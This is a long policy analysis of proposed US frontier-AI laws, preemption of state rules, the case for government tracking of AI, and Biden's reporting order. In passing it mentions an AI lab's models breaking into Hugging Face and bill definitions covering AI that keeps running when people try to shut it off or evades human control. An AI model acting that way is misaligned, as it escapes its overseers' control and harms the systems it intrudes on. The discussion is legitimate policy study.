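| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million in computing to train and $500 million in yearly revenue | Keep the ability to shut a system down; obey shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order |
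| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce Department rules would cover | Let the NSA review a model before release | Commerce Department and NSA | None reported |

The fourth, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, is still an outline in a broader AI framework he released in July. According to Crowell & Moring, NIST would lead a process to test and verify models, and the act would ban software meant to get around AI safety controls.

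The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on inspection. Every developer above the computing line would publish a report on each new model by the time it is released, and would report serious safety incidents. Large developers would also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The very largest would hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for making that comparison, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their license.

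An earlier draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act, used revenue alone to determine which developers it covered. As the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, a well-funded lab with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having to meet any of the draft's requirements. The July bill only partly fixes this, because such a lab would have to publish reports but would not be audited. The audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years.

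None of these duties would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The bill would require large developers to register and pay a fee, but it would not let the Commerce Department reject a complete registration. A long queue for assessments is also less of a worry, because the duty to hire a verifier begins only after the department has licensed one with room for new clients, and developers can release a model before the verifier reaches a verdict. A company that could not find an available verifier might still be fined, though.

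The government could stop a model only by emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after concluding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might wait more than a month to see a judge.

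The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let Homeland Security issue an order only after deciding that a serious incident had already happened. The order would have to be proportionate, for example by cutting off certain users instead of shutting down the whole system. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system. Requiring that ability seems modest. But the bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published its model for download would probably fall outside it, and nobody could switch off all the downloaded copies anyway.

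The American AI Security Act comes closest to licensing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Before releasing or substantially changing a model, developers would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, plus a possible 30 more, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, MeriTalk reports, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work.

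The bills also differ on what happens when officials fail to act. Under the American AI Security Act, a late review lets the company release its model, so the public bears the risk if the agency is understaffed. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security has five days to answer a company's request to reconsider an order, and silence counts as a refusal. The company therefore bears the burden of delay, which is reasonable after a serious incident but would be much harder to defend before every release.

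All three bills were in House committees in late November. The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 cosponsors from both parties. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted a vote on his bill before the new Congress. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Bans and a government-run project

Some Democrats want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public from its risks. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when a person tries to turn the system off. Crowell & Moring also cite reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve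 themselves, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Some current models may already meet parts of these definitions, so whether the bills would cover them depends on how many criteria a model must meet, and how fully.

In the most active role, the government would build frontier AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think national security officials would leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood what it could do. He also argued that private labs could not protect their secrets from China, and that such a powerful technology needed a clear chain of command. He expected the leading labs to join more or less willingly, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship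 with its weapons contractors than to a seizure.

So far, the government has left development to competing private companies, in both the June order and the September accord. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but only if policy changes sharply within about two years.

### Objections to licensing and nationalization

Common objections to licensing and nationalization include Dean Ball's worries about concentrated power and lost talent. Defenders of a larger government role have answers of varying strength to these objections.

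The first difficulty is scope, because no agency could certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. The usual answer is to review only a few extreme dangers, as the American AI Security Act would. Deciding which models need review is harder. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, a restriction probably meant to protect small companies from a regulator that kept expanding its reach.

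Licensing also invites political pressure, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models make this a practical concern. The FRONTIER Act would limit that pressure by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to give written reasons for restricting the models on that ground. But officials could still have used export controls by citing a different concern, such as foreign access. The final decision would also rest with the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. These protections are much better than none, but they would not stop a determined administration.

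Reliance on foreign talent is a bigger problem for nationalization than for licensing. American labs employ many researchers from abroad, and the government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. Anthropic's trouble keeping foreign nationals off two models in June suggests how disruptive a classified project could be. The Manhattan Project is somewhat reassuring, since Enrico Fermi led work on its first reactor while still an Italian citizen. But he was a refugee in wartime, whereas today's researchers could go to another country or employer.

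The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. After a takeover, Congress would also have to fund the data centers that private investors now pay for. Aschenbrenner's model avoids most of these costs because the companies would remain private partners. But they would also keep much of their influence, which weakens the case for public control.

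Nationalization would not completely solve the incentive problem either. A government cannot go bankrupt like a company, but the officials running a project would not personally pay for a disaster, and citizens generally cannot sue the federal government unless it has agreed to let them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A government project would therefore need its own outside checks, and secrecy would make those harder to arrange. Of the four objections, political pressure seems the most serious for licensing, and cost and talent the most serious for nationalization.

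### Why a company would ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for binding federal rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Seven weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The competition argument probably explains part of the request. OpenAI had good reason to spend more on containing its models, and a national rule would make its rivals spend more too. A federal law might also replace the differing state laws OpenAI has to follow, and meeting a federal standard would make it easier for a company to defend itself after an accident.

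The FRONTIER Act gives little support to the suspicion that large companies want rules to shut out smaller ones. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the top tier, and a start-up below the computing threshold would have no obligations under the Act.

Large companies have more to gain from the part of the bill that limits the states. A developer that wants to avoid strict rules may well prefer one moderate federal law to several tougher state laws, and could sincerely call that preference support for regulation. Knowing what a company wants to happen to state law helps in judging its request for national rules.

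### Should federal rules be a floor or a ceiling?

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from adding anything. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have switched between the two in their revisions.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum standards states now set into a federal maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing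 in return".

The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. This addresses much of Haworth's complaint. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute preferred this version and praised its narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

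Carson's objection still applies to frontier safety laws. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The word "new" in the clause could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, which would spare existing statutes, or any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The summary points to the broader reading, but courts would have to decide which is correct.

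On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place and overriding weaker ones. She had not released new bill text by the end of the month. Lieu has said he would reject a ceiling, so the change may make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House. It may also lose Republican votes, including that of the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte.

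The case for a ceiling is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. With only a floor, the strictest large state would in practice set the rule for the whole country, even though people elsewhere had no vote on it. Matt Schruers's trade group, CCIA, also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about a clause limited to catastrophic risk.

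Those who want a floor reply that Congress is slow and may set the federal standard too low. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the 1 December panel that even three years of preemption would be "a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. The July bill divides the work in a fairly similar way, but Fiefia's own Utah proposal would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the bill would let only the federal government impose those requirements.

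A floor also has a practical problem. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), one of the open questions is who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might demand faster incident reports than the federal law but from fewer companies, and a court would then have to decide which law was stronger. Matching the best state protections in federal law, as Alan Butler suggests, would avoid much of this because states would have less reason to add their own.

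The July bill does leave states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could ask to receive the companies' reports and could sue for the $1 million daily fines, which gives some protection if the federal government chose not to enforce the law. That makes the ceiling easier to defend, provided the federal standards are strong. States could enforce weak standards but not strengthen them. Because the clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, a ceiling without a working federal system would leave the public and the government knowing less about frontier AI than they do now.

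## Why track frontier AI whatever the policy: the argument tested

Researchers who want the government to track frontier AI now, without waiting for the disputes over audits, licensing and preemption to end, put the case in different ways. Most of it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Federal officials have to make decisions that depend on what frontier systems can do, even if they never regulate a developer.
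2. They lack reliable information for those decisions, and the market will not supply enough of it unprompted.
3. Better information would improve some of the decisions.
4. Agencies need years to build the staff, methods and contacts for gathering it, so they cannot wait until a danger is obvious.
5. Tracking costs less than the mistakes it would prevent.

Therefore, the government should track frontier AI now, whatever its policy on regulation.

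### Four versions of the argument

The oldest version of the argument assumes the least about AI. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, pointed out that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but did not regularly measure AI. They predicted that new systems would keep surprising officials, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The AI Kill Switch Act, with its apparent gap over the Hugging Face breach, fits that description fairly well.

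Their proposal is also the least intrusive. Governments would read published research, follow benchmark results and test products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to a company's intellectual property.

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, start from much higher stakes. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what benefits and risks it would bring. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight, and that agencies need years to prepare for it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. The measures they propose include company reports, whistleblower protections,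 model tests, hiring and better security at the labs.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, by Nick Marsh, has the more specific goal of making a US-China agreement to slow AI development possible. It is a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, most of whose staff tentatively agree with him. He thinks only a handful of people in the federal government understood the situation in 2025. He would therefore have Congress create a small joint committee, with subpoena power and its own expert staff, to investigate advanced AI for two years. He would also have agencies build a registry of AI chips that records where they are and who owns them.

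Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes furthest. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that governments should keep the ability to halt frontier development altogether. He calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and offers resident inspectors at the labs as a further option.

A committed opponent of regulation need not accept all of this. Winter and Bullock argue that oversight is inevitable by pointing to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone wants private citizens to buy freely. But computers also have major military uses, and people buy them freely. Barnett acknowledges that close monitoring of training may not suit a system based on liability or company reports. It would be even less useful to a government that never meant to restrain anyone.

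Whittlestone and Clark need to assume only that officials make decisions about AI, but their method would miss models that labs haven't released yet. In general, the more information a proposal would collect, the more its supporters must already believe about the danger.

In a July essay, Bullock (2026) argued that people with most worldviews should prefer building capacity to the status quo. Supporters of strict rules would find it too little but better than nothing. Companies might later be glad of it, because a sudden public demand for regulation would do them less harm if the regulators were competent. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney similarly favors policies that work across as many AI timelines as possible.

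### What a hands-off government still decides

A government that never regulates AI developers still has networks to defend. The June order told agencies to strengthen security across federal systems and critical infrastructure, partly through a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and to give state and local authorities better defensive tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that AI models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with little human input.

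Some of these networks are in poor condition. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, cites a 2025 inspector general's finding that the Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing its cyber weaknesses. He also cites an estimate that private owners hold between 50 and 85 percent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and many of them run old systems they can no longer patch. Nobody can fix all of this at once, so officials have to decide which systems to repair first. That depends on what models can attack now and how soon cheap models will be able to do the same.

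Agencies also choose which AI systems to buy. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from October, would bar Chinese-developed open models from government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. How sensible the ban is depends partly on whether those models contain hidden weaknesses, and finding out requires testing them.

Export controls require harder judgments. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centers. To judge either decision, officials need to estimate how much the chips would improve Chinese models and how far behind those models are.

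Diplomats face a similar problem. Marsh suggests that a first agreement with China should cover only openness about AI progress and checks on each other's large data centers. American negotiators would need to know what their own companies had built and have some way to judge whether China's account was true.

An emergency leaves the government little time to learn about an AI system. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to find out why through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts may help, but they are a poor substitute for an agency that already knows the system. Winter and Bullock also argue that a better-informed government can respond to an emergency with less intrusive measures.

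So officials cannot avoid decisions that depend on AI capabilities. But for most of these decisions they need tests of released models and intelligence on foreign labs, not the training records of American companies. Network defense is the main exception, because defenders benefit from a warning before a model with new hacking skills is released.

### When information is worth having

Information has practical value only if it can lead someone to choose differently. A simple model from decision theory shows how good the information has to be.

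Suppose officials must either leave a new AI model alone or restrict it. The model is dangerous with probability p. Leaving a dangerous model alone causes a loss of H, restricting a safe one causes a loss of C, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. Without more information, leaving the model alone has an expected loss of pH, and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The officials should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

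Now suppose they can test the model first. The test raises an alarm for a dangerous model with probability s, the detection rate, and for a safe one with probability f, the false-alarm rate. If officials restrict the model only after an alarm, they lose H when the test misses a danger and C when the alarm is false:

Expected loss with the test = p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fC

The test's value is the amount by which this falls below the smaller of pH and (1 − p)C. If it is no lower, officials do better to ignore the test, and the test's value is zero.

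The numbers in this table are illustrative. In every row H is 100 and the detection rate is 80%.

| Case | p | C | f | Loss without test | Loss acting on test | Value of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger fairly likely | 10% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Danger unlikely | 1% | 10 | 10% | 1 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Danger unlikely, better test | 1% | 10 | 2% | 1 | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Danger unlikely, cheaper response | 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.299 | 0.691 |

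When the chance of danger is 10%, officials without a test would restrict every model and lose 9 on average. Acting on the test cuts the average loss to 2.9. The whole gain comes from letting through safe models that officials would otherwise have restricted.

When the chance is only 1%, officials without a test would leave every model alone, with an expected loss of 1. Acting on the same test would raise the expected loss to 1.19, because more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The test would reduce the expected loss only if its false-alarm rate were below about 8%. At a rate of 2%, the expected loss would be 0.398.

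The last row is the most relevant to a hands-off government. Officials could respond to an alarm with something cheaper than a restriction, such as warning hospitals and paying for urgent repairs to their networks. If this cost 1 instead of 10 and prevented the harm just as well, the cruder test would be worth 0.691. That figure is too high, because real repairs would not prevent all the harm. Still, a test may be good enough to justify a warning even if it is too crude to justify holding back a product.

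Even a perfect test could only reduce the loss to zero, so no test can be worth more than the loss without it, which is 9 in the first row. However large H is, this limit cannot rise above (1 − p)C, because officials could always avoid the danger by restricting everything. Winter and Bullock think that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over. Because of this limit, their claim can hold for spending on information only if restricting AI would also cause enormous losses, which they probably believe, given the benefits they expect from AI.

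Nobody knows the values of p, H and C, but the conclusion does not depend on the particular numbers. Tracking makes sense "regardless" of policy only if the information is good enough to change some decision and the improvement is worth more than the cost of getting the information. Someone certain that no model will ever be dangerous sets p at zero and has no use for a test. Bullock accepts this limit and does not try to persuade readers who are sure that advanced AI is hype.

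The direct costs have been small so far. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, though their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email.

### Why the information has to come early

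A test result is much less useful if it arrives after a model's release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If half of the correct alarms in the first row of the table came too late to act on, the effective detection rate would fall from 80% to 40%, and the expected loss would rise from 2.9 to 6.9.

AI has been changing so fast that warnings are likely to come late. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If an agency took two years to hire experts and set up its tests, a model that cost $100 million to train at the start would cost about $11 million by the end at the low rate and less than $30,000 at the high one, even if chips got no cheaper. The high rate may well be wrong, but even the low one would let many more organizations train such a model than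 the agency had planned to watch.

In the summer of 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor later vetoed it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the two amounts are not quite comparable. Winter and Bullock nevertheless conclude that the bill's definition would have been more or less obsolete within months.

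The gains of 2026 were more alarming. In April, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. Frazier reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for extensive cyberattacks. The June order gave agencies two months, until 1 August, to design its voluntary framework. That is quick for a government, but the government had those two months only because both companies had decided on their own to withhold these tools from the general public.

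Much of this progress is hard to see from outside. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some labs report that current AI systems write most of the code used to create the next ones, which could speed up development further. Marsh warns that much of the work already happens in secret and that the government may lose track of where the frontier is.

Barnett adds that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because developers make many copies during training and cannot reliably prove that they have deleted them all. He therefore wants governments to act before the evidence is clear. This argument is a good reason to gather information early, but a weaker reason for his more intrusive measures, since it would support almost any precaution against almost any feared technology.

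Early information also commits a government to much less than early rules do. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made the law mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock admit that much of the preparation they recommend will be redundant if AI progress levels off. The country would then have wasted some money. But if progress continues, extra spending may not make up for a late start, because it takes time to find experts and to get companies to trust an agency with their information.

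### Would tracking grow into control?

Libertarians have reason to suspect that an agency with more knowledge will look for ways to use it. The June order included a statement that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The American AI Security Act, a bill that followed five months later, would make review by the NSA compulsory. The voluntary program may not have led to the bill, since fear of models like Mythos could explain both, but Congress can make an existing review compulsory more easily than it can create a new one.

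Some supporters of tracking strengthen the objection. Whittlestone and Clark list greater influence over AI development as one of the two aims of measurement. Barnett says that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He means this as a point in favor of the infrastructure, but an opponent of regulation could fairly take it as a warning.

Winter and Bullock propose oversight by Congress and the White House as the safeguard. White House oversight offers little protection when the president misuses the power. They recognize this danger when they discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and it is why they left broader emergency powers off their list. Marsh also admits that bringing more AI experts into government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive branch concentrate power, though he considers the risk minor.

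A better reply is that the government has intervened even when it knew little. The June export controls on Anthropic's models were based on verbal evidence, and a proper test might have justified them or made them unnecessary. Frazier, a Cato Institute fellow who wants AI to spread quickly, argues that the president has no legal basis for vetting models before release. If he is right, only Congress could make vetting mandatory, and it would have to vote on it publicly. He would also give any AI law an expiry date and have it reviewed regularly.

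Congress could set limits on the testers too. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a law could forbid the center to approve models or punish companies. Fear of government control is strongest as an objection to resident inspectors and a chip registry, which would provide most of what the government needs to enforce a halt. It is a fairly weak objection to testing products already on sale.

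### Trade secrets

Details of a frontier model can be very valuable to a rival, so a government database of them would attract spies. Whittlestone and Clark would avoid most of this problem by having the government collect only what any customer can see. Winter and Bullock would have companies publish the less sensitive facts and report the rest privately to an agency able to protect them.

Companies seem to find this tolerable. Winter and Bullock found that when the Biden administration proposed private reports, none of the AI companies concerned objected to the basic idea in their public comments. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed the need to handle the information securely. Companies might be less accepting under an administration that had punished one of them.

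Officials can also reduce the risk by asking developers for less information. They can learn that a model can break into a power company's network without knowing how the developer trained it. Starting with small amounts of information would give the agency practice in protecting it, whereas an agency that began collecting only in an emergency would probably be more careless.

Security can even work against tracking. Marsh worries that data centers secure enough to keep out foreign spies would also make AI progress harder for others to see, so a company could race ahead in secret. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system. If so, he points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, China has fuller access to them than the US government does. This has not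 been established, but if he is right, keeping American officials out does little to protect the companies' secrets from the country they fear most.

### False assurance

A bad test can be worse than no test if a good result makes people less careful. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Barnett thinks that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

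The harm from this depends on what people would have done otherwise. In the first row of the table, officials would have restricted every model, so trusting the test leaves them worse off if it catches fewer than about 19% of the dangerous ones. When danger is unlikely, they would have left every model alone, so a missed danger adds nothing to their loss. False assurance mostly hurts people who would otherwise have been careful, such as a hospital manager who puts off a repair after reading that a new model passed its tests.

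Political pressure could make a test less reliable without outsiders noticing. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently become involved and the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear someone could soften the findings to please the tech industry, while others hope the connection will bring the center more attention and money. If officials suppressed alarms, the true detection rate would fall while outsiders went on trusting the old one.

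Frazier notes, however, that the British institute's findings on Mythos and GPT-5.5 agreed with the companies' own assessments. That is encouraging, although two tests can agree because they both miss the same problems. The best protection is for testers to publish what they looked for and how often their methods have missed something, so that readers don't mistake a test that found no problems for proof of safety.

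### Information without the power to act

People who want binding rules worry that the government will see a danger coming and be unable to stop it. According to MeriTalk, Representative Gottheimer contends that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. He has a point on the narrow question of whether a model should go on sale, because officials who cannot restrict a model have to allow its release even if a perfect test shows it is dangerous.

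Officials can still respond to the result by warning the owners of vulnerable networks, refusing to buy the model or tightening export controls. The June order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and prosecutors would benefit from knowing which attacks to expect. A company may voluntarily hold back a model once it learns what the model can do. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections could win veto-proof majorities in Congress, and evidence of a real danger might win over more members.

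The information still has to reach someone who can use it. Whittlestone and Clark thought their own proposal could easily fail if a government's measurement office had poor connections to decision-makers. They recommended starting with small projects that answer a question some official already has. CISA, for example, might want to know which kinds of power plant software current models can attack.

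Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could leave every model alone unless independent testers found one that could disable a regional power grid, and decide in advance who could then restrict that model and for how long. A hands-off legislator might accept this because nothing would change unless the danger turned out to be real. Supporters of regulation would have the power in place before it was needed. Both sides would still have to agree on the trigger, and with today's benchmarks they would have trouble writing one that caught real dangers without also being set off by harmless models.

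## What developers tell the government about models in training and in internal use

The federal government has required frontier developers to report on unreleased models only once, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order lasted less than 15 months, and a rule requiring regular reports never took effect. It is still the most detailed plan any administration has produced for tracking models before release, and a new reporting system would face many of the same problems.

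### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such a model might, for example, find and exploit software flaws, evade human control, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model with safeguards against misuse was still covered, which was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

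Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for ways a model could do harm, and what the company did in response.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power. Until the department set its own thresholds, these applied:

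| Subject of the report | Default trigger |
|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small model trained on genetic data could help someone design a pathogen. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That provision relied on a separate law on economic emergencies.

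Section 4.2 called for companies to report test results but did not expressly order them to run any tests, and it gave officials no power to stop a training run. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, nonetheless described the section as imposing both testing and reporting requirements.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected its first answers from developers through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would make this reporting routine.

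Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop.

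The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that complying with the rule would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. If only five companies had to report, as Winter and Bullock expected, each would spend about 1,000 hours a year. That is far more work than sending a few emails, but still trivial for a company with billions to spend.

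The rule set no clear limit on what officials could ask. Besides the topics listed in the order, the questions could cover any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A company worried about government discretion could reasonably have wanted a shorter, fixed list.

The answers would have been confidential, because the law behind the rule bars the government from publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Confidentiality would have protected trade secrets but made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the bureau was using the information well.

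### Could the Defense Production Act support it?

Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Title I of the Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and perhaps force companies to accept contracts. Biden used Title VII, which lets the government collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

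The bureau reasoned that military suppliers would need to build frontier models into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This reasoning fits the wording of the Act fairly well, and the bureau already used the same power to survey other industries. But quarterly questions about whether a model can copy itself look more like safety supervision than an ordinary industry survey.

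Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) called the reporting duty a novel use of the Act, because it seemed to cover developers that had no contract with the government. The foundation, which favors limited government, sued on the day the bureau issued its survey. It asked only for records, under the Freedom of Information Act, explaining why the administration had invoked the law, so even a complete victory would not have settled whether the reporting duty was legal.

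In February 2026, during the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he might invoke the Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting duty that Republicans had called "overreach". He also thought Biden's order had made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI. So a president of either party who wanted to restore the reporting duty would have a decent but untested legal argument.

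However, the Act is an unreliable long-term basis because Congress has to keep renewing it. In December 2025 Congress moved its expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A 2025 edition of the same report lists four provisions that do not expire, and the reporting power is not among them. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was turning to the Act again in October, which suggests that at least part of it was still available.

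In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) adds the principled objection that administrations of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. A statute written specifically for AI reports would answer that objection and could also limit the questions officials may ask.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that many rules the order had called for remained in place after its revocation in January 2025 while agencies worked on rescinding them. The reporting rule could not remain because the bureau had never finalized it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal two months before the revocation. The order's most lasting effect is probably the 10²⁶ threshold,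 which California law and the FRONTIER Act both use.

### A cheap first filter

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can check it with simple arithmetic before training starts. For a large language model, a common estimate of training computation is:

Operations = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Caputo puts the data used for leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. The model sizes below are hypothetical:

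| Model | N | D | Operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
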